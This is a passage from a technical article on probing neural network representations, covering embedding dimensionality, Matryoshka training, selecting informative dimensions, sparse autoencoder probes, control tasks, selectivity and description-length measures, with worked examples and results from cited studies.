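To find out why, Tsukagoshi and Sasano estimated the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. They gave gte-Qwen2 the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts with different instructions and found that the instruction changes how much variation the embeddings retain. The estimate was 22 with classification instructions, 11 with clustering instructions, and 32 to 38 with instructions for retrieval or sentence similarity. An intrinsic dimension of 22 doesn't mean that 22 coordinates determine the rest, because the embeddings may lie on a curved surface, just as a circle has an intrinsic dimension of one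 but spans two directions.

In *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026) reduced both the number of dimensions and the number of bits used to store each one. The table gives gte-Qwen2's best results at four storage limits, as percentages of its original scores.

| Storage limit | Classification | Clustering | Sentence similarity | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.0 | 100.2 | 100.5 | 99.2 |
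| 1% | 100.0 | 100.1 | 100.4 | 96.0 |
| 0.1% | 100.0 | 98.1 | 87.1 | 52.1 |
| 0.01% | 99.5 | 77.6 | 53.5 | 5.9 |

In the last row, each embedding has only 8 bits, so there are at most 256 different embeddings. A search system can't rank one document above another if they have the same embedding. But four of the five classification tasks have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a comment is toxic, and one bit is enough for those. The classification score barely moved even though almost all the information about the text was gone.

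The 99.5% comes from two directions fitted to the data, with 4 bits each. The first eight coordinates of the embedding, with 1 bit each, kept 93.2%.

### Matryoshka training

Some developers build this kind of redundancy in on purpose. Matryoshka Representation Learning (Kusupati et al., 2022) trains a network so that the first few dimensions of its representation are useful by themselves, the first few dozen are more useful, and so on.

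Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026), in *To MRL or not to MRL*, write the loss for one example as

Σₘ cₘ L(Wₘ h₁:ₘ, y).

Here h₁:ₘ is the first m dimensions of the representation, Wₘ is a classifier for that size, y is the correct label, L is the ordinary training loss, and cₘ is the weight given to each size. The paper's own experiments used sizes of 64, 128, 256, 512 and 768. The first 64 dimensions contribute to all five terms, while dimensions 513 to 768 contribute only to the last. Training therefore encourages the model to put the most widely useful information in the earliest dimensions.

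Takeshita and colleagues trained five pairs of encoders that differed only in whether they used Matryoshka training. The ordinary encoders usually performed better until about 80% of the dimensions had been removed, and Matryoshka training helped only beyond that point. So ordinary training already makes embeddings robust to moderate cuts, and the Matryoshka loss mainly improves very short embeddings. The Matryoshka encoders also had much higher variance in their early dimensions.

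*Ovis-Embedding* (2026), a technical report from Alibaba on encoders for text, images, video and audio, notes that Matryoshka training could make the full-length embeddings worse. The developers instead trained a small adapter to shorten the embeddings afterwards.

A Matryoshka model is trained to summarize its full representation in its leading dimensions, so the first 64 are not a typical sample. Random subsets can still work in these models. Nanda and colleagues also found diffused redundancy in a Matryoshka version of ResNet50, where the designed subsets clearly outperformed random ones only when the subsets were very small.

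### What a steady score can hide

A subset of dimensions can keep most of the full layer's accuracy and still lose important information about the property the probe predicts. CIFAR10 has ten classes of equal size. If a probe on the full layer is equally accurate on all of them, a probe on a subset could misclassify every image in one class, match the full layer's accuracy on the other nine, and still have 90% of the original accuracy.

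Nanda and colleagues found that as they removed neurons, accuracy dropped mainly on a few classes in every dataset and model they examined. They warn that using fewer neurons for efficiency could therefore be unfair to some groups.

When accuracy is near 100%, a small drop can also mean a large increase in errors. In the averaging example, halving the number of neurons lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the error rate rises more than twentyfold, from 0.04% to 0.9%. That increase would be a serious problem for a monitor that checks millions of requests.

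A general measure of similarity may not reveal the problem either. Nanda and colleagues used centred kernel alignment, which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs. The score between a random subset and the full layer hardly varied across image datasets, although the subset's accuracy varied a great deal.

The largest losses occurred when language models generated text. Takeshita and colleagues removed half of the final representation in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, along with the matching part of the matrix that turns it into token scores. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 0.9% or 1.4%, depending on which half they removed. Qwen's fell from 76.6% to 4.5% or 1.1%.

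One reason may be that small errors accumulate over a long answer. If a damaged model produced an acceptable token 95% of the time, and one bad token spoiled the solution, it would get a 100-token solution right only 0.6% of the time.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, the full Llama and Qwen models scored 51.87% and 50.12%, barely above the 50.07% a system would get by declaring every question unanswerable. All four shortened versions scored exactly 50.07%. That is 96.5% of Llama's full score and 99.9% of Qwen's, but these percentages are high because the full models did little better than that baseline.

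The collapse on GSM8K doesn't prove that the remaining half lacked the necessary information, because the researchers didn't retrain the model's readout. Suppose a readout adds the four coordinates of (3, −1, 2, 6) to get 10. If we delete the first and last coordinates, the same readout gives 1. But a new readout can still recover 10 from the remaining two by multiplying them by −2 and 4 and adding the results.

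The classification tests train a new classifier on the shortened embeddings, while the retrieval tests compare the embeddings directly. This difference doesn't seem to fully explain why retrieval is harder, because clustering doesn't involve training a new classifier either, and Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that gte-Qwen2 lost only 0.8 points on clustering with 128 dimensions. Retrieval seems to be harder partly because it depends on finer distinctions between texts.

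## Can the dimensions that hold a given property be found?

If a random half of a representation can predict a property almost as well as the whole, a few well-chosen dimensions might do so too. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) calls the search for these dimensions intrinsic probing. Besides showing that a property is decodable, as an ordinary probe does, an intrinsic probe should show which dimensions the prediction needs.

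### The search problem

Let C be a subset of the dimensions, h_C the values of h in those dimensions, and y the property. For a chosen size k, the researcher looks for the subset that gives the correct labels the highest probability on held-out examples:

C* = argmax over |C| ≤ k of Σₙ log p(yₙ | h_C,ₙ).

In general, each subset of dimensions needs its own probe. BERT's 768 dimensions form 294,528 pairs and about 2 × 10²² subsets of ten. The general problem of choosing a subset is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

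A greedy search takes much less computation. It starts with the best single dimension and repeatedly adds whichever one most improves the prediction. But choosing 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions this way still requires training 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 probes for one property. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) gives 37,893, which is the total for 51 dimensions.

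### Training one probe for all subsets

Researchers have found three ways to avoid retraining. The simplest is to train one linear probe on all the dimensions and rank them by the size of their weights. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, did this for translation and language models built from LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. They added two penalties to the probe's loss:

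λ₁ Σ|wᵢ| + λ₂ Σwᵢ².

Neurons can be ranked by their weights in a probe trained with L1 and L2 penalties. The L1 penalty pushes small weights to zero. The L2 penalty spreads weight across correlated neurons, where L1 alone might keep just one of them. The ranking therefore depends partly on how the researcher sets the penalties.

In one translation model, a probe on all the neurons identified English parts of speech with 93.5% accuracy. When Dalvi and colleagues set all but the top-ranked 10% of neurons to zero, accuracy fell to 69.8%, and when they kept only the bottom 10%, it fell to 15.8%. But when they retrained the probe on each group, it reached 89.1% with the top group and 80.6% with the bottom group. The lowest-ranked neurons therefore had plenty of usable information, which the original probe had obtained from other neurons. Both retrained probes scored below the 91.6% from giving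 every word its most common tag.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues made greedy search practical with a different kind of probe. For each value v of a property, such as past or present tense, they fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the representations, with mean μ_v and covariance matrix Σ_v. Bayes' rule then gives

p(v | h_C) ∝ p(v) N(h_C; μ_v,C, Σ_v,C).

To get the probe for a subset C, one deletes the entries of μ_v and the rows and columns of Σ_v for dimensions outside C. This takes almost no time, so one round of training is enough for every subset.

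The Gaussian probe's drawback is that many dimensions don't follow a normal distribution. Its estimate of the information about a property sometimes fell when a dimension was added, although adding a dimension can't reduce the true information. Stańczak and colleagues later tested the probe on all 768 dimensions of multilingual BERT. Its average estimate was about −1,067 times the property's entropy, while the true value must lie between 0 and 1 times the entropy. A probe can produce an estimate this low by giving some correct answers a probability very close to zero.

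Their own method trains a single linear probe on many different subsets, setting the missing dimensions to zero each time. It treats the subset as an unobserved, or latent, variable:

p(y | h) = Σ_C p(C) p(y | h, C).

This sum has 2⁷⁶⁸ terms, so the algorithm samples a few subsets at each step and maximises a lower bound on the likelihood. It also learns which subsets to sample.

Stańczak and colleagues compared the methods on 29 pairs of a language and a grammatical attribute. The better version of their probe beat the Gaussian one in half of the experiments with 10 random dimensions and in 99% of those with 250. Their fast method uses the same weights for every subset, which can make it seriously underestimate the information a subset holds. On six attributes, their probe recovered an average of 21% of the property's entropy from 50 random dimensions, while probes retrained for each subset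 recovered 36%.

### How many dimensions does a property need?

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used k-sparse probes, linear classifiers with at most k non-zero weights, to look for more than 100 features in seven Pythia language models. The table combines some of the paper's results with those of the earlier studies.

| Property | Network | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
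| The word is the name of a month | LSTM translation model | A couple |
| The word is a noun, verb or adjective | LSTM translation model | Several dozen for each |
| Grammatical attributes, averaged over 36 languages | fastText | About 10 |
| Grammatical attributes, averaged over 36 languages | BERT | About 35 of 768 |
| The text is in French | Pythia | 1 |
| The phrase is "social security" | Pythia | 3 |
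| A factual statement is false | Pythia | About 1,024 |

These numbers aren't strictly comparable because each study used a different cutoff. Dalvi and colleagues counted the neurons that made up the top 25% of a probe's total weight. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues looked for the point at which adding dimensions stopped helping much. To detect false statements, Gurnee and colleagues kept adding neurons until accuracy levelled off at 90%. They suspect that this probe detects a general pattern of confusion after an unexpected word rather than falsehood.

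The number of dimensions that hold a property also depends on the network. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) found that the neurons for a given property were more localised in XLNet than in BERT.

Training a network on a particular task can greatly reduce the number of dimensions needed. In *Few Dimensions are Enough*, Fukuhata and Kano (2025) fine-tuned BERT separately on eight language tasks and then kept only two dimensions of its final output, choosing the pair on validation data. With two dimensions, accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive was 94.2%, compared with 94.8% with all 768. On a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 75.1%.

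These results are weak evidence about how BERT represents the same properties before fine-tuning. When Fukuhata and Kano kept BERT's original layers fixed and trained only two new layers on top, accuracy on the film reviews was 78.4%. Fine-tuning trains the network to represent the answer in a form that a linear classifier can use. The direction that holds a yes-or-no answer usually involves many coordinates, so many different pairs of coordinates can reveal it.

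### Noise-cancelling dimensions

In Jin and colleagues' example of a sufficient direction, one coordinate was useless alone but necessary for cancelling noise. Neurons like that cause trouble for most ways of choosing dimensions. Suppose a property y is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and two neurons have the values

h₁ = y + n and h₂ = n,

where n is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3. Alone, h₁ predicts y correctly 63.1% of the time and h₂ does no better than guessing, but h₁ − h₂ = y.

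Now add a third neuron, h₃ = y + m, where m is independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. Here is how three common ways of scoring neurons would treat them:

| Neuron | Accuracy alone | Difference between class averages | Weight in the best linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ = y + n | 63.1% | 2 | 1 |
| h₂ = n | 50% | 0 | −1 |
| h₃ = y + m | 69.1% | 2 | 0 |

Testing the neurons one at a time again discards h₂. Greedy search limited to two neurons also misses the best pair, h₁ and h₂, because it starts with h₃, the best single neuron. It then adds h₁ and reaches 72.6%. Adding h₂ instead wouldn't have improved on h₃ alone.

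Gurnee and colleagues' most rigorous method can also miss h₂. For small k, it finds a provably optimal set of neurons, but only among those that pass an initial filter. The filter keeps the neurons with the largest difference between class averages, and for h₂ this difference is zero.

Ranking by weight finds the right pair here, but the weights don't show where the property is. h₂ has as large a weight as h₁ but contains no information about y, and the probe uses it only to remove noise from h₁. A zero weight also doesn't mean that a neuron is uninformative, since h₃ has zero weight and is the best single predictor of the three.

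The size of a weight also depends on the neuron's scale. If h₂ were 10n, it would hold the same information, but its weight would be −0.1. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues warn that weight-based rankings are sensitive to variance, to regularisation (penalties like those above) and to correlations between dimensions.

### Good probes and good rankings

Researchers usually judge a ranking of dimensions by how well a probe predicts the property from the top k. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that a high score may reflect a good probe instead of a good ranking. To test this, they tried the linear and Gaussian probes with both their own and each other's rankings. They also tried a third ranking based on differences between class averages, the reverse of all three rankings, and a random order.

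They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer on multilingual BERT. In almost half, all three rankings beat the random order, which beat all three reversed rankings. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with the neurons ranked worst than the linear probe did with those it ranked best. In other cases the linear probe outperformed the Gaussian probe in the same way, because the Gaussian probe modelled the data badly.

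Comparing rankings with the same probe avoids this problem. Antverg and Belinkov did this and found that even the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of neurons, but worse for larger sets. They attribute part of the Gaussian probe's success to memorising the labels of particular words, which would raise its score without improving its ranking.

Even a good ranking may not identify the neurons that the network uses. Antverg and Belinkov set neurons to zero while BERT was running. In most cases, they could remove about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without changing the model's predictions. Either the network doesn't use those neurons or others can take their place.

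They then tried to change a word's gender or tense by shifting the selected neurons instead of removing them. They moved each neuron towards its average for the other gender or tense, and moved the highest-ranked neurons furthest. A change counted as a success if BERT predicted the same word in a different form, such as "slept" for "sleeps". Shifting the top 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 changed 37% of the predictions in this way. Setting the same neurons to zero produced no such changes.

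The ranking by class averages usually did worse than the other two at prediction but better at changing BERT's output. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information encoded in a representation overlaps with the information the model uses, but isn't the same. The ranking's advantage in changing the output may come partly from the test, which moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class averages and so will tend to favour a ranking that puts neurons with large differences first.

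The noise-cancelling neurons show why prediction and intervention can call for different sets of dimensions. Predicting y perfectly requires both h₁ and h₂, but changing y from −1 to 1 only requires adding 2 to h₁, because that raises h₁ − h₂ by 2.

### Are single neurons meaningful?

All these methods look for a subset of the existing coordinates. This makes the most sense for the neurons inside a language model's feed-forward blocks, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Gurnee and colleagues probed these neurons for that reason.

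The coordinates of the residual stream are different. Suppose we rotate the whole representation, replacing h with Rh, and replace each matrix W that reads from it with WRᵀ. The result is the same, since

WRᵀRh = Wh.

If we rotate the residual stream and adjust everything that reads from it and writes to it to match, the network behaves as before, apart from details such as normalisation. So there's no strong reason to expect a property to line up with one coordinate, although quirks of the training algorithm can make some coordinates special.

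The number of dimensions that a property needs can therefore depend on the choice of axes. If we rotate the pair (h₁, h₂) by 45 degrees, one new coordinate is (h₁ − h₂)/√2. That coordinate predicts y perfectly by itself, so the count falls from two to one without any change in the information. The 35 dimensions for BERT have the same ambiguity, because they come from the output of a layer. (Counts based on repeated erasure also depend on the coordinates.)

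Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 feed-forward neurons that best identified a two-word phrase with the 50 best of a set of random mixtures of neurons. The individual neurons were more predictive, so they are better units to probe than arbitrary directions.

Each of the three "social security" neurons also activates on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly than on "social security". Only their sum separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers checked. The researchers interpret this as superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

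The French neuron seems more specialised. In the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters), setting one such neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other languages. In the largest (6.9 billion), the increase was only 0.2%. A single neuron can therefore predict a property very well even when the network hardly depends on it.

A neuron can also score highly for one property while responding to others. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers very accurately in the probing dataset, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest occurred on section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score much.

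### Sparse autoencoders

If neurons aren't the right units, researchers can try to learn better ones. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large set of features, called latents, and reconstructs each representation from the few that are active. Each latent adds a fixed direction to the reconstruction, and researchers hope that each one corresponds to a single concept.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether these latents make better probes. They used 113 yes-or-no datasets and an intermediate layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. Their main autoencoders had between about 16,000 and 1 million latents. For each dataset, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the classes and trained a linear probe on them. They compared this probe with methods that used the original representation, including ordinary linear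 probes and small neural networks.

For each dataset, the researchers chose the method that performed best on validation data and measured it on test data, once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. Including the autoencoder probes slightly lowered average test performance, even though they performed best on validation data for 14 datasets. These probes also gave no consistent advantage with few training examples or unbalanced classes. In a direct comparison, ordinary linear probes also did better with mislabeled examples or altered test data.

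An earlier study by other researchers took each latent's highest value across all the tokens in a text and found a small advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, autoencoder probes won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine tokens, using a learned attention rule.

These results date from February 2025. The researchers also compared eight autoencoder designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in the newer ones. They present their work as one piece of evidence about autoencoders, not as a verdict on the whole approach.

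Latents are easier to interpret because researchers can inspect the texts that activate each one. In one dataset the task was to detect the phrase "living room", and a single latent ranked a positive example above a negative one 99% of the time. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, this fell to 64%, close to the 50% expected by chance, because the latent activated on the English phrase but not on the French one.

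## Is the probe reading the representation or learning the task itself?

A probe can score well on a property that the network never computed. In Dalvi and colleagues' experiments, assigning each English word its most common tag was correct 91.6% of the time. A probe could do about as well even if the representation encoded only each word's identity, because it could learn a tag for every word in its training data.

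Testing a probe on held-out sentences doesn't rule out that it learned the task itself, because those sentences repeat words from the training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves its input. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, whereas Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers.

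### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's solution is to train the same kind of probe on a second task, called a control task, that involves no grammar. Suppose a corpus contains only four words. The researcher draws a random label for each word and keeps it wherever the word occurs:

| Word | Part of speech | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| the | Determiner | Verb |
| dogs | Noun | Verb |
| run | Noun or verb | Determiner |
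| began | Verb | Noun |

The parts of speech in both "the dogs run" and "the run began" are determiner, noun, verb. But the control labels are verb, verb, determiner for "the dogs run" and verb, determiner, noun for "the run began". Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to identify each word and memorise its label.

The researcher trains one probe on the real labels and another on the control labels, using the same representations, and tests both on held-out sentences. Then

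selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on the control task, the 97% is weak evidence that the representation encodes grammar.

A simpler check is to shuffle the labels separately for every example. A probe may memorise the shuffled training labels, but they don't help it predict the labels of new examples, so its held-out accuracy stays near chance. If each word instead has a fixed random label, the probe can reuse memorised labels when those words reappear in the held-out data. The highest possible accuracy on this control task is the share of held-out words that also appeared in training, plus some correct guesses on the rest.

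### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model that computes an embedding for each word and passes it through two LSTM layers that add context. They used 45 part-of-speech tags. These are some of the results for the first of the two layers:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
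| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with a neural network added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task. The extra flexibility was useful almost entirely for memorising words, though even the linear probe memorised a lot.

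Dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't raise selectivity. Such methods are meant to close the gap between training and test accuracy. A memorised word label is also correct on test data, so closing the gap doesn't discourage memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did raise selectivity, with almost no loss of accuracy. (One passage in the paper gives 45 units.) Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights could also raise it.

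A linear probe for 45 tags can depend on up to 44 directions. When Hewitt and Liang limited it to 10, its accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on parts of speech but by 7.2 on the control task. So ten well-chosen directions are nearly enough for a linear probe to identify parts of speech, but less adequate for identifying words.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The next table gives the linear probe's results on both layers and on an untrained layer with random weights.

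| Representation | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

Layer 1 gives the highest accuracy and layer 2 is hardly better than random weights, but layer 2 gives the highest selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 is closer to the word embeddings, so a probe can more easily use the word's identity as a clue. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better. Selectivity alone can't settle this, because layer 2 would also have higher selectivity if both layers encoded parts of speech equally well and layer 2 had lost some information about the word's identity.

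### Untrained networks

Researchers were comparing trained networks with untrained ones before Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) trained probes on several LSTMs, including one with random weights. The probes on the untrained LSTM scored within 3 points of those on the best trained model for parts of speech, and within 8 points for supertags, a set of 1,327 more detailed grammatical categories.

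With only 1% of the labeled sentences, the untrained LSTM fell below every trained model and below a baseline that gives each word its most common tag. The best trained model lost just 2 points on part-of-speech tagging.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were recovering the neighbouring words and memorising which combinations went with which tags. They tested this by training probes to identify the neighbouring words, and the probes did better on the untrained LSTM than on any trained one. Random layers mix their inputs without discarding much. The injectivity theorem also applies to transformers with random weights, so an untrained transformer preserves the information in its prompt.

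Probing an untrained network can reveal a problem that shuffled labels miss. *Learning to Read Out* used both checks on three tasks involving numbers. Probes with shuffled labels scored below 0.56, close to chance, but probes with the correct labels scored 0.86 to 0.89 even when the language model was untrained. These probes could have learned a value for each number from its token, because the test pairs were new combinations of numbers from the probes' training data. The paper concludes that these tasks don't show that the model encodes the comparison between the numbers.

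*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) reports a similar result for a network that designs molecules. Linear probes could predict chemical properties from the network's representations, but they did almost as well on an untrained network with the same architecture. The scores for drug-likeness differed by only 0.005. The input already describes the atoms and bonds, and the architecture combines them in a way that makes these properties easy to predict.

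Training sometimes increases accuracy substantially. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers added vectors to the activations of a 32-billion-parameter language model and used probes to decode them. In one setting, accuracy was 18.3% before training and 76.9% after the model trained on 8.4 billion tokens.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely compare their findings with results from randomised networks. Its title refers to a study in which a standard analysis found brain activity related to social emotions in a dead salmon. In the paper's demonstration, a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a BERT model with entirely random weights. The paper also recommends partial controls, such as randomising some blocks but keeping the trained embeddings, to test whether the embeddings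 already contain the information.

### Control accuracy depends on the representation

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running a control task on trained GPT-2 and on GPT-2 with its weights reset to random values. Besides ordinary probes, they tried a method that keeps GPT-2's weights fixed and trains a series of vectors placed before the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the label.

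| Method | Parts of speech, trained | Parts of speech, untrained | Control, trained | Control, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 38.8% | 48.8% | 35.8% |
| Neural-network probe | 94.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 13.1% | 74.5% | 7.7% |

All three methods did much worse on the control task when the weights were random. Control accuracy therefore depends both on how much the probe can memorise and on how easily it can identify words in the representation. Hewitt and Liang partly anticipated this, since they explain the difference between ELMo's layers by arguing that words are easier to identify in one than in the other.

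The two checks also give conflicting results for prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, at 19.8, compared with 40.8 for the linear probe. But on the untrained model it is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least about the task by itself. Selectivity is easiest to interpret when a researcher compares ordinary probes on the same representation.

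Untrained baselines can also differ from one another. Random weights lowered control accuracy in GPT-2 but raised it slightly in ELMo. One likely reason is that Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers after them.

### Is the distinction real?

Pimentel and colleagues say that asking whether the representation encodes a property or the probe learns it poses "a false dichotomy". They think the purpose of a probe is to estimate I(Y; h), the Shannon information that the representation h carries about the property Y. The best-performing probe gives the closest estimate, so they see no reason to restrict it. They also question penalising memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language.

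Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction by splitting the probe's cross-entropy into three parts:

cross-entropy = H(Y) − I(Y; h) + KL(p ‖ q).

Here p is the true probability distribution of Y given h, and q is the probe's estimate of it. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p and is zero when they match. A low loss can therefore come from an informative representation or from a probe that fits the true probabilities closely.

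In the film review example, the best linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.469 bits whether it receives all three numbers or only the projection h·w. The three numbers determine the verdict, so the probe's loss on them is all divergence. When the probe receives only the projection, the divergence is zero and the loss comes from the information that the projection lacks.

Pimentel and colleagues' advice is correct for estimating I(Y; h), because for a given representation only the divergence depends on the probe. But by their own argument, every layer that preserves the input holds the same Shannon information about Y, including layers of an untrained network. They acknowledge that estimating this information therefore can't show which layer makes a property easy to use.

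However, a researcher who always chooses the most selective probe can miss information in the representation. Hewitt and Liang also probed for dependency edges, which link each word to the word it depends on grammatically. The equivalent of a linear probe reached 91.0% with settings chosen for selectivity, and a neural network with two hidden layers reached 92.8%. They conclude that the simpler probe can't use some of the information about sentence structure.

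### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues propose a different kind of baseline, which changes the representation instead of the labels. A control function c processes h, and the gain is the information that this processing loses:

G = I(Y; h) − I(Y; c(h)).

They prove that the gain equals I(Y; h | c(h)), the information h holds about Y beyond what c(h) provides. In their comparison of BERT with fastText, c(h) is the word's fastText vector, so the gain is the information about Y that context adds.

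The control function can also be a projection of h onto a subspace, Bh, so the same formula can compare a representation with part of itself as well as with a baseline. The gain is then I(Y; h | Bh), which is zero exactly when Bh keeps all the information h has about Y.

The gain is hard to estimate. For English parts of speech, the estimate was 0.16 bits when the fixed vectors came from fastText and 0.41 bits when each word had its own arbitrary code. As long as no two words share a vector, both kinds of vector identify the word, so the true gain should be the same. The difference between the estimates must come from how easily the probes could learn from each kind.

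Zhu and Rudzicz argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent ways to choose a probe. Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. Hewitt and Liang's labels don't meet this condition, because each word has a fixed label that can be looked up once the word is identified from the representation.

Zhu and Rudzicz also ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by both criteria. The rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 means identical rankings. They describe this as high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one criterion gave correlations of 0.06 to 0.18. But correlations this low are weak evidence that the two criteria are equivalent.

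### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures both how well a probe performs and how much effort it needs. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the representations make the labels easy to predict, she can send a short message.

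In the online version of this method, Alice sends the labels in blocks that end at positions t₁, t₂, …, t_S. There are K possible labels, and Bob has no information about the first block, so each of its labels costs log₂ K bits. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block. A label in the next block costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gives it. After each block, they train a new probe on everything sent so far. The total is

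L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(y from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | h),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels and i runs from 1 to S − 1.

For example, suppose there are 800 yes-or-no labels and two tasks on which the probe ends up equally good. The table gives the probability that the probe assigns to each correct label.

| Labels | Probability, real task | Bits | Probability, control task | Bits |
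|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.5 | 100.0 | 0.5 | 100.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.9 | 15.2 | 0.6 | 73.7 |
| 201–400 | 0.95 | 14.8 | 0.8 | 64.4 |
| 401–800 | 0.95 | 29.6 | 0.95 | 29.6 |
| Total | | 159.6 | | 267.7 |

The control task has a longer code because the probe needs more examples to learn it. Voita and Titov also used a second method, which adds the code length of the probe's weights to that of the labels, and got similar results.

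On ELMo's word embeddings, their standard probe predicted the control task's random labels more accurately (96.3%) than parts of speech (93.7%). Yet the online code was longer for the random labels (302,000 bits) than for parts of speech (173,000 bits). Accuracy on these embeddings was higher for the random labels with eight of the ten probe designs they tried, but the code was shorter for parts of speech with all ten.

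Description length and selectivity can rank layers differently. In the same experiment, selectivity was higher for layer 2 of ELMo, but the code for parts of speech was shorter for layer 1, at 96,000 bits compared with 115,000. Parts of speech are easier to learn from layer 1, perhaps partly because words are also easier to identify from it. Easier word identification can shorten the code, but it lowers selectivity.

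### Separating a property from its position

Giving each word a random label makes sense for properties of words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to extend the idea to properties of whole sentences. One approach is to identify a simple clue the probe could be using and build control labels that depend only on that clue.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this for position in a text. They had the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from 25 tasks by writing out their reasoning. They then patched the representation of each reasoning token into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They called a representation "recovering" if this produced the correct answer and "failed" if it didn't, and trained linear probes to tell the two apart.

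Representations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore beat chance by detecting the position and predicting the success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls:

- The origin control gives every representation at a given position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among representations at the same position. If 30% of those at position 10 recover the answer, 30% still have that label, but which ones is random.

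The performance metric is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen recovering representation above a randomly chosen failed one. Chance is 0.5. The table gives averages over the 25 tasks.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Position therefore explains only a small part of the probes' success. Each probe was also tested on questions it hadn't trained on, so it couldn't have memorised particular chains of reasoning. But these controls don't rule out other clues. If patching from numbers succeeds more often, for example, a probe might do well by detecting that a token is a number. Testing for that would require shuffling the labels among similar tokens.

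### What selectivity leaves out

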